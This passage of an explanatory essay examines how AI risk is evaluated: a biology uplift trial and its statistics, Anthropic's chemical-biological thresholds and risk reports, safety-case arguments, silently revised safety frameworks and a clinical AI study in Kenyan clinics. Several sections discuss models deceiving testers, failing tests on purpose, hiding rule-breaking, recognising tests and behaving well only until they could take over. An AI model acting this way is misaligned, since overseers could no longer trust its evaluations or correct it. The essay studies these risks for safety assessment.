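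The participants' records suggest why. The models gave fairly good explanations of how to grow cells, but they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People who used the models more were not noticeably more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

### What "no significant difference" means

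The p-value of 0.76 for the main outcome means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI 76% of the time. It does not mean there is a 76% chance that AI makes no difference. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 successes (17%) for the difference to be statistically significant.

The 95% interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced the rate by about three quarters, multiplied it by 2.6, or done anything in between. The difference between the rates is −1.4 percentage points, and a standard calculation gives an interval from about −10 to +7.

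These two intervals support different conclusions. The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that AI would raise the completion rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, a rise of 21.6 points and slightly more than a doubling. Because so few people succeeded without AI, the result is consistent with a doubling but not with a rise of 21.6 points. If a developer had claimed beforehand that AI would raise the completion rate by no more than 10 points, the trial would support that claim, but it would not support a claim that AI less than doubles the number of novices who succeed. Someone worried about weapons that could kill thousands of people might find even a doubling unacceptable.

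The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose AI doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. With about 76 people in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.8 percentage points. To be significant, the observed difference would have to exceed 1.645 × 4.8, or about 7.9 points. The expected difference is only 6.6 points, so the trial's power, or its chance of detecting an effect of this size, would be about 39%. Hong and colleagues calculate a power of 36% for a doubling of the odds of success and 73% for a tripling.

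To find out how many people a trial needs in each group for 90% power, researchers can use this formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates and p̄ is their average:

n = [1.645√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 1.282√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The researchers chose the size of the trial by planning for rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which give an n of about 75. For rates of 6.6% and 13.2%, n is about 350. The tasks were much harder for novices than the pilot work had suggested. Biology experts and experienced forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

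### How far the result carries

Even a much larger trial of this kind would not directly test whether AI helps people make weapons. The participants used harmless materials in a fully equipped laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Someone working on a real weapon would also have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory. Success would therefore be rarer outside the trial, but it is unclear whether AI would make more or less difference. AI might be especially useful for the steps the trial left out, such as planning and logistics.

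The participants also differed from the people who cause most concern. They were paid volunteers who could work on the tasks only during their daily sessions and were not allowed to study at home. A determined group could spend longer learning to use the models well. Experts could ask better questions and catch more of the models' mistakes, so they might gain more from the same model, although they also need less help. One of the trial's senior researchers points out in a METR essay that the trial addressed only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Trials with teams of experts would be harder to run, partly because success is harder to define in new research.

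The models were also old by the time the results came out. At the start, the AI group had o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, among others. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end, and the paper appeared six months after that. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the study as a snapshot of mid-2025 and a baseline for later comparisons. That seems right, and the results can't show that the models of late 2026 give novices little help.

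### Later trials with newer models

Uplift trials were rare before this one. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for six other large developers. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without Claude. Trials of this size can detect only very large effects. If one person out of ten succeeded without the model, six out of ten would have to succeed with it for the difference to be statistically significant in the kind of test Hong and colleagues used.

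Anthropic later ran a larger trial of planning with Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from general release in April 2026. Biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, a significant difference. However, *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment, reports that no participant produced a plan that expert graders judged both highly uplifted by the model and credible to carry out.

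This study and the laboratory trial measured different things, which could explain why their results seem to conflict. This study gave a 2026 model to experts writing plans, while the laboratory trial gave 2025 models to novices handling cells and DNA. A model could easily improve an expert's plan without improving a novice's technique. Researchers would have to repeat the laboratory trial with newer models to find out whether they help more.

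The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR argues that finding people who can run such studies is a bigger obstacle than money. It also argues that developers can't wait for a trial before every release, since four leading models came out while this one was under way. It proposes large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests still predict uplift. Developers would rely on the written tests in between and tighten a model's safeguards if a trial showed more uplift than expected, which works only if they haven't published the model's weights.

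### How Anthropic decides without such a trial

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological risks. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

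Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether a model has reached CB-1. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, on which Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, on which experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic concluded from these and other results that the model "may cross" the threshold, and applied the safeguards it would use for a model that had definitely crossed it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also treats that model as having CB-1 capabilities.

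Under this policy, Anthropic acts as though the danger were real when a result at CB-1 is unresolved. An uplift study can show that the effect is above some limit, that it is below it, or neither. The laboratory trial did not rule out a doubling, and written tests leave even more uncertainty. Anthropic had already taken the same approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out dangerous uplift, according to its *System card* (2025). Opus 4 was one of the models in the laboratory trial, which began the following month. The trial's null result doesn't show that this caution was a mistake, since a doubling remained possible.

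At CB-2, Anthropic requires more evidence before concluding that a model has crossed the threshold. It decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It held this view "with some uncertainty" and restricted the public version's help with sensitive biology anyway. If the decision was wrong, these safeguards reduce the potential harm from public use, but not from use by the vetted organisations that get fewer restrictions.

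Some of the evidence lacked a comparison group working without AI. In one exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with a language model specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Teams with a specialist in plant disease did only slightly better than the others, and the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But every team had the model, so the exercise could show whether generalists had caught up with specialists, not how much the model had helped.

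### Whether these tests would catch a sudden change

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. The results were modestly better than before. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but criticises how Anthropic reached it, asking what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Anthropic had not specified one.

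The 15 days are a guess, since nobody did the work without the model. Still, Anthropic could use a measure like this to make its claim easier to falsify. For example, it could announce before the next exercise that it would treat the model as having reached CB-2 if any report scored 6 or more for feasibility. Without such a rule, the company can always describe each new model as only slightly better than the previous one.

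A fixed score would not remove Mowshowitz's other doubt. Mowshowitz expects that at some point a model will bring a step change, or someone will find a way around the weaknesses that now limit these models, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." Some of those weaknesses may lie in how people use a model or in the tools around it, and METR notes that outsiders can take months to build better tools for a new model. A test that was accurate before release could therefore be out of date within months, so Anthropic would need to repeat it while the model was in use.

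## Safety cases for harms that must not happen once

Repeating a test can show that a model has become more dangerous, but some harms are too severe to measure by counting failures. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the first failure would be a disaster. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of the highest acceptable chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe while it is deployed. By the rule for failure-free tests, it would take about 3,000 similar deployments without a catastrophe to show from experience that the risk is that low. The paper proposes that developers instead make a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

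### From reactors and aircraft to AI

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Offshore energy, aviation and other industries followed. By 2014, three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to the claims and evidence that support it.

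A safety case can support a claim that nobody could test directly. Suppose a reactor overheats only if its main cooling pump and its backup both fail to start. Engineers can't run the reactor for a million years, but they can start each pump thousands of times. If each fails once in 1,000 starts, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million starts. A critic can then challenge the assumption of independence, because a single flood could disable both pumps.

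A bad safety case can also give false comfort. After the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that evaluators would concentrate on how a system might fail. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a risk case against the developer's safety case and that regulators hear both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But they share the worry about what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which a document is used merely to approve what the developer had already decided to do.

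### Building a case for an AI system

Clymer and colleagues divide the work into six steps. Here is how a company might follow them if it wanted to offer a coding agent to banks:

1. Define the system and the decision. The system includes the agents, the other software and the staff who review suspicious activity. The decision is whether to give 20 banks access for a year.
2. Specify unacceptable outcomes. "No catastrophe" is too vague, so the company lists events such as an agent shutting down a national payment system.
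3. Justify assumptions about the setting, for example that thieves can't steal the model's weights and that banks will obey the terms of service.
4. Divide the system into smaller parts, such as one agent and the software that monitors it.
5. Argue that each part is acceptably unlikely to cause any of the listed outcomes by itself.
6. Argue the same for combinations of parts. A thousand agents might overload a payment system even if each made only a few harmless requests.

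For the last two steps, the company can use four kinds of argument, which Clymer and colleagues illustrate with a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber couldn't steal the diamond under any realistic conditions, perhaps because the robber is a baby who can't walk. In a control argument, the robber is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could steal the diamond but wouldn't. In a deference argument, the owner hires a security firm and takes its manager's word that the diamond is safe. For AI, the manager would be another AI system whose judgement people had good reason to trust.

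They expect developers to move through these arguments in roughly that order as models become more capable. Trustworthiness is much harder to establish than inability, because a model that behaves well in every test may still misbehave in a rare situation the tests didn't include.

### Arguing that a model lacks the ability

An inability argument is that a model can't do the harm even without restrictions. If that's true, it doesn't matter who uses the model, how it tends to behave, or whether any safeguards work. To support the argument, the developer lists ways to cause the harm, finds safe proxy tasks that would be easier than causing it, and shows that the model fails these tasks even after training on examples of success.

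*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through such an argument for cyberattacks. Its main example is a person without technical expertise who uses a model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The argument aims to show that the model does not make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice". The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters.

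Suppose apprentices solve 30% of these exercises and the model solves 5 out of 50. The 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is about 20%, so it is probably worse than the apprentices at exercises like these. The table simplifies the rest of the argument, and its numbering shows which claims support which. "Tested" means the developer has the result, "testable" means a feasible study could provide one, and "judged" means the claim rests mainly on expert opinion.

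| Claim | Status | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Judged, from 1.1 and 1.2 | An attack that depended on the model and did more harm than the agreed limit |
| 1.1. It adds no unacceptable risk of familiar kinds of attack | Judged, from 1.1.1 and 1.1.2 | Such an attack, of a familiar kind |
| 1.1.1. The developer has identified the easiest dangerous attacks | Judged | An easier one that is missing from the list |
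| 1.1.2. The model can't bring a non-expert up to apprentice level | Testable, but argued from (a) to (e) | A trial in which non-experts with the model match apprentices |
| (a) It does worse than apprentices on the exercises | Tested | A repeat of the test in which it matches them |
| (b) A model that fails the exercises would be little help in a real attack | Testable in part | A model that fails them but helps people break into a realistic copy of a network |
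| (c) The testers got the best performance they could from the model | Testable | Better prompts, tools or training that raise its score to the apprentices' level |
| (d) The model did not fail on purpose | Testable in part | Further training that quickly reveals a skill it had hidden |
| (e) It will stay this weak for as long as people use it | Judged in advance, testable later | A new tool or modification that makes it much better |
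| 1.2. It adds no unacceptable risk of new kinds of attack | Judged, with monitoring after release | A harmful new kind of attack that depended on the model |

The developer has tested only (a). Goemans and colleagues also assume several claims without supporting them. They can safely assume that every attack is either familiar or new, since it must be one or the other, but their assumption that evaluators have identified all the main reasons a test might underestimate a model could easily be false.

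Small doubts about each premise add up. If an argument needs ten independent premises and each is 95% likely to be true, there is only a 60% chance that all ten are. A model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so this doesn't mean there is a 40% chance of disaster. But the argument can't provide 99.9% confidence unless each premise is about 99.99% certain. The template treats claims as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could assign them probabilities.

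Claim 1.2 has a more basic problem, which is that nobody can design a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. The template therefore relies on noticing new attacks after release and taking the model offline. This means responding only after a failure, when a safety case was supposed to prevent one. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the harm might happen too quickly for this to work, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

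Inability arguments also expire as models improve. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network the UK's AI Security Institute has built to test hacking skills. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, without human help or any route the designers had deliberately left open. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right condition for testing inability. The simulation didn't show that the models could evade a skilled security team or reliably break into real organisations. But a developer could hardly argue that a model with these skills couldn't help a non-expert.

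Clymer and colleagues recommend demonstrating a margin of safety by showing that a model also fails much easier versions of a dangerous task. Sol's failures on Zero Energy, for example, were good evidence about Sol, but a score of zero on the hardest test doesn't show how close the next model is to passing it.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument of this kind about the company's own models. Its chapter on misalignment rests on eight main claims. One, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is close to an inability argument. Others concern trustworthiness, or the chance that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned.

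For example, the report claims that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It cites four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic thinks each kind makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger claim, but only if they wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason. The report's list of limitations includes two possible shared causes of error: models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities may change suddenly with scale.

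Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in these arguments. In its first risk report, in February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk may still have been very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report in response.

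The review of the August chapter was based on less information. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

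Events have also contradicted parts of Anthropic's case. In August the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters had been off for 11 months and that Anthropic downgraded a verdict from February as a result. The filter lapse was a failure at the third of Clymer and colleagues' steps, because an assumption about the setting turned out to be false. Someone could have discovered the lapse by checking the filters, but not by testing the model.

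To its credit, Anthropic revised both conclusions publicly. However, words like "low" make it hard for anyone outside the company to say how much unfavorable evidence should change a conclusion.

### Hazards that appear after training

The engineers in the reactor example know what a pump is supposed to do and can study it on its own. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* argues that AI developers can't rely on this kind of knowledge, because they discover much of what a model can do only after training it. There may also be no correct answer to compare the model's output with. And if a government department builds a tool on a company's model, the company may change the model without notice.

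The paper proposes that developers link each claim in a safety case to test results and monitoring data, and revise the claim when they discover a new ability or change the model. Where there is no correct answer, they would argue that the system is no worse than what it replaces. The paper applies its method to a tool that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts.

Updating a safety case as new hazards appear suits a tool whose mistakes officials can find and correct. It is less helpful for preventing a catastrophe, because the update comes too late if the first sign of a new hazard is the disaster itself. Developers would have to look for new abilities during training and before each wider release, when they can still stop the training or the release.

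Feakins and colleagues go further and argue that AI researchers have copied only the last part of the method. In aerospace, a safety case covers a system from its earliest design until it goes out of service. Engineers judge an aircraft's safety by the decisions they made throughout its development as well as its test results. Most safety cases for AI focus on whether a finished model is safe to release. A fuller case would include earlier decisions, such as whether to remove dangerous biology from the training data. This would give evaluators more to examine, although nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour from its training data as well as engineers can predict a wing's strength from its design.

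### Why apparent success can mislead

*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes, presents the strongest objection to trusting a safety case built on good test results. It gives four reasons why an AI system that looks safe may not be.

The "Lance Armstrong problem" is that good behaviour and skilful concealment can look the same. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean, until investigators found that he had run a sophisticated doping programme. If developers change a model's training and then see less deception, the model may have become more honest or better at not getting caught.

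The "King Lear problem" is that good behaviour may last only while people are in charge. Lear's daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom, and an AI system might similarly behave well as long as people can shut it down. Karnofsky compares this with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which turned on their emissions controls only in laboratory tests. Regulators could catch Volkswagen by testing cars on the road, but testers can't safely give an AI system a real opportunity to take over to see what it does.

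The "lab mice problem" is that today's systems may be too limited to show the behaviour that researchers need to study, just as doctors can't learn everything about human disease from mice. This point is weaker now than when the essay appeared, because models have started hiding their rule-breaking in ordinary use and researchers can study real examples. But the "first contact problem" remains. If AI systems become far more capable than people, nobody will have experience of how such systems behave.

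These problems are most serious for trustworthiness arguments. An inability argument avoids most of them, except that a model might fail a test on purpose. Goemans and colleagues suggest checking for this by training the model on successful examples, which should bring out a hidden skill, though they admit the training could fail to do so. Control arguments allow for a model that behaves badly, but they depend on people or software to catch it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

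The best reply to the Armstrong problem is to test the tools for detecting deception. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests training two models that behave identically in a given set of situations. One follows instructions sincerely, and the other would disobey if it thought nobody was watching. Developers would then have to identify the deceptive one by examining what happens inside the models. The chance of getting 20 pairs out of 20 right by guessing is about one in a million. If developers did no better than chance, their tools would be no help in a safety case. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because a model that researchers have trained to deceive may differ from one that learned to deceive on its own.

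### Engineering terms and unverifiable claims

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a 2025 paper from the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of borrowing terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from established fields and changing their meaning to support claims that nobody can verify. They are particularly concerned about military uses, where the terms may lead people to believe that a system meets standards it has never met.

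In traditional engineering, a safety case must show that a system used for a particular application in a defined environment meets a risk limit set beforehand. At the strictest of four standard levels, a safety function may fail no more than 0.01% of the times it is needed. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", which include neither a probability nor a definition of catastrophe. They also argue that elected governments and regulators should decide how much risk is acceptable, and that engineers should only estimate the risk.

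Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical limit because they think that nobody can yet reliably connect test results to one, and that using a number would suggest a precision they don't have. They seem to be right, but they concede much of the criticism by saying so. Their template still has substance, because people could discover that individual premises in it are false. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves accept that the same diagrams can be useful for general reasoning. But the template can't show that a system meets a limit, which is what the term "safety case" implies to an engineer.

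*Affirmative safety* addresses the part of the complaint about who decides. It proposes that regulators set the risk limits and that developers be required to show they stay below them. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. Developers would submit evidence about a model's outputs, internal workings and training, and about the company's security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies.

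Placing the burden of proof on the developer doesn't improve the evidence. Nobody could confirm from experience that a model meets a limit of 1 in 100,000, and nobody can calculate its risk the way it was done for the reactor's pumps without measured failure rates for the model's parts. Regulators who enforced such a limit strictly might have to reject every highly capable model, including harmless ones. If they accepted expert opinion instead, the numerical limit would add little.

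A more modest reply is to make the smaller claims easier to check. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposes ten mechanisms for doing this. Some are institutional, such as outside audits, rewards for people who find safety problems, and shared records of incidents. Others rely on software, such as logs that let an auditor reconstruct what a developer did, or on hardware, such as precise measurement of the computing power a project used. None of these could show that a model will never cause a catastrophe, but an auditor with access to the right logs could have noticed well before 11 months had passed that Anthropic's biological filters were off.

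### When the threshold moves

Outsiders can't check a claim against a standard that has changed without their knowledge. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the safety frameworks in which companies state how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous. For eight revisions, the company had published some account of what it changed. These accounts omitted 30% of the material changes and described another 34% only in general terms, such as by naming the type of commitment affected.

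In one change, Google DeepMind reworded a threshold for models that speed up AI research, replacing "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. If a model made research three times as fast as in 2020–2024, outsiders could have said under the old wording that it had crossed the threshold. The company could now reply that tripling is not substantial, or that it had a different historical period in mind.

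Relaxing a threshold after a model fails can make a pass much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones would pass a test by scoring below a threshold. A safe model is then 4.5 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. Now suppose that whenever a model fails, there is a 50% chance that the company will relax the threshold enough for it to pass. The pass rates rise to 95% and 60%, so a safe model is only about 1.6 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. Readers who don't know about the change will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

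Zhu found that 75% of the material changes to companies' existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. If new commitments are included, that share falls to just under half of all changes. Companies didn't fully identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu doesn't show that any company moved a threshold to let a particular model through, and makes no claim about motives.

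These percentages depend on judgements about what counts as a material change and whether an announcement identified it. Language models from Anthropic did much of the classification, including for Anthropic's own framework, and Zhu was the only person who checked it. When two other Claude models classified a sample, the percentages changed by a few points but the pattern stayed the same.

Zhu recommends that the law require companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. California already requires companies to justify material changes, and the EU's code of practice asks for a changelog, but a company can satisfy either with a general description. Anthropic has published marked-up versions for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in February 2026. Its August risk report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and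 for new biological and chemical weapons. To know whether those risks have grown since February, readers therefore have to check whether a different verdict reflects a change in the models or in the threshold.

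## AI advice in Kenyan clinics: from model accuracy to patient outcomes

A clinic can learn whether an AI tool helps its patients by phoning them a week later, whereas nobody can safely observe whether a model would cause a catastrophe. Yet developers often report only how accurate the model is. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* (Abrol, Chia and colleagues, April 2025) sets out four levels of testing between an accurate model and a healthier patient. The framework comes from the Agency Fund, a nonprofit funder; the Center for Global Development, a think tank; and J-PAL, a research network known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes.

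For an AI helpline for pregnant women, the levels might work like this:

1. Model evaluation asks whether the AI behaves as intended. Experts write ideal answers to typical questions, and evaluators compare the model's answers with them.
2. Product evaluation asks whether people use the product as intended. Evaluators count how many women contact the helpline and how many come back.
3. User evaluation asks whether it changes what people think, feel or do, such as whether women with danger signs go to a clinic.
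4. Impact evaluation asks whether it improves people's lives. Evaluators compare the health of mothers and babies with and without access to the helpline, ideally in a randomised trial.

Because a product that fails at one level usually fails at the next, Abrol and colleagues advise funders not to demand a trial before a product has passed the cheaper tests. A helpline that nobody contacts, for example, can't make anyone healthier. A product that succeeds at one level can still fail at the next, since callers may distrust excellent answers or follow good advice to a clinic that has run out of medicine.

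The first level can also be easy to pass. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which updates the framework, suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 test items. A model that got all 50 right could still fail about 6% of the time.

### Good advice that clinicians ignored

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a one-year internship and works without a doctor in the room. In February 2024, Penda added a button to its medical records system that sent the visit notes to a language model and returned advice. Penda called the tool AI Consult, and by July it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

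Two studies gave good reason to expect the advice to be accurate. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports that leading models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than local clinicians on a five-point scale when tested on written cases from Rwanda. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 real visits from July to September 2024 and found that the advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them.

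The tool did worse at the next two levels. Clinicians used it in only 47% of consultations during those months, and when they used it, they changed nothing in 62% of the reviewed visits. OpenAI calls this difference between what models can do and how people use them the "model-implementation gap".

The reviewers also judged that 7.8% of the responses contained harmful recommendations. Clinicians at least partly adopted 58% of these, but only 22% of the beneficial ones. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

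Penda's quality team had audited 100 earlier visits and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. If 7.8% of responses had been harmful by that team's standard, it would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding none. Penda's team and the later reviewers probably used different standards. Many of the 37 responses that the later reviewers classed as major safety concerns were judgement calls. Most of them were cases in which the model had failed to correct a mistake already in the notes, and a single reviewer had flagged 10 of them.

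### The 2025 rollout

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025. The new version checks the notes automatically whenever a clinician finishes a section. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may ignore. A red warning pops up, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can still reject the advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when Penda gave this version to half its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. The study covered about 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April, with 57 clinicians who had the tool and 49 who did not. The researchers came mostly from Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study.

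To count errors, the researchers gave the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits to 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya. The physicians didn't know that the study concerned an AI tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. These are the results for the main period, which began on 1 March:

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
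|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11.3 |
| Tests ordered | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 13.9 |

The last two columns imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, and the share with a diagnostic error from about 35% to 29%.

Physicians often disagreed about whether the same visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement among physicians who don't know which group a visit belongs to tends to hide a difference between groups rather than create one, so it doesn't undermine the result.

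A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool typically wrote 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. If a clinician asked about a symptom but didn't write it down, the physicians could have counted an error that never happened. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect better record-keeping. Korom and colleagues raise a similar concern about their use of language models as graders, since AI Consult encourages clinicians to write notes that a language model would rate highly. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings.

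### What changed between the stages

During the first month, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the tool's last response on at least one part of the notes was red. For comparison, it also ran the tool in the background for clinicians who couldn't see its responses. At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the warnings were making little difference.

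Penda watched clinicians at work and found that one cause was late advice, because the system had slowed down as more people used it. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and Penda adjusted the warnings to leave out tests its clinics didn't offer. From March, it also appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to encourage use of the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'. The rate of unresolved warnings fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

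The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% afterwards. The active campaign probably mattered, as Korom and colleagues infer from this difference, but the intervals for the two periods overlap. A rough calculation gives about a 7% chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the true effect had not changed. Penda also improved the software in the first month, so the comparison can't separate the effects of faster advice and coaching. The main result therefore reflects the tool and the campaign together, and a clinic that only installed the software might see less benefit.

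The benefit also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, which matters in a busy clinic.

### Fewer errors, but not necessarily healthier patients

Penda called patients eight days after their visits, and more than 60% did not respond. Among those who did, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. If the tool made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time. Korom and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

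The study therefore supports the claim that clinicians with the tool and the campaign made fewer errors, as physicians judged them from the notes, but not that patients were healthier. Fewer errors may not lead to healthier patients, since many illnesses in primary care clear up whatever the clinician does. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet about 96% of the patients who answered felt better within eight days.

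Patients' own reports can also mislead. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9% compared with 12.3%). This may be because some patients wanted an antibiotic and were satisfied to get one, even though it did them no good. If researchers had measured health by repeat visits to other clinics, they might have concluded that inappropriate prescribing helps patients.

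### How large a trial would have to be

If the fall from 4.3% to 3.8% was real, a trial would need about 24,400 patients per group, or 49,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting it when testing for a change in either direction at the usual 5% significance level. This estimate comes from adjusting the formula used earlier for the biology trial. Penda's rollout had answers from about 15,000 patients.

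The formula assumes that patients are independent, but patients of the same clinician share the effects of that clinician's habits. Planners of a later trial at Penda allowed for this by multiplying the number of patients by 1.5. The table uses the same factor for several possible effects, with rates similar to those at Penda.

| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Patients needed in total | With the factor of 1.5 |
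|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not feeling better after eight days | 4.3% | 3.8% | 49,000 | 73,000 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% | 1.0% | 4,600 | 6,900 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% | 1.5% | 21,600 | 32,400 |
| Death or hospital admission within 14 days | 0.4% | 0.3% | 110,000 | 164,000 |

The factor of 1.5 assumes about 90 patients per clinician, so a trial of 73,000 patients would need about 800 clinicians, and Penda has just over 100. Running the trial for longer with the same clinicians wouldn't make up the difference, because each extra patient would mostly add information about a clinician already in the trial. On the planners' assumption, 100 clinicians could never provide more evidence than about 18,000 independent patients would.

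### The randomised trial

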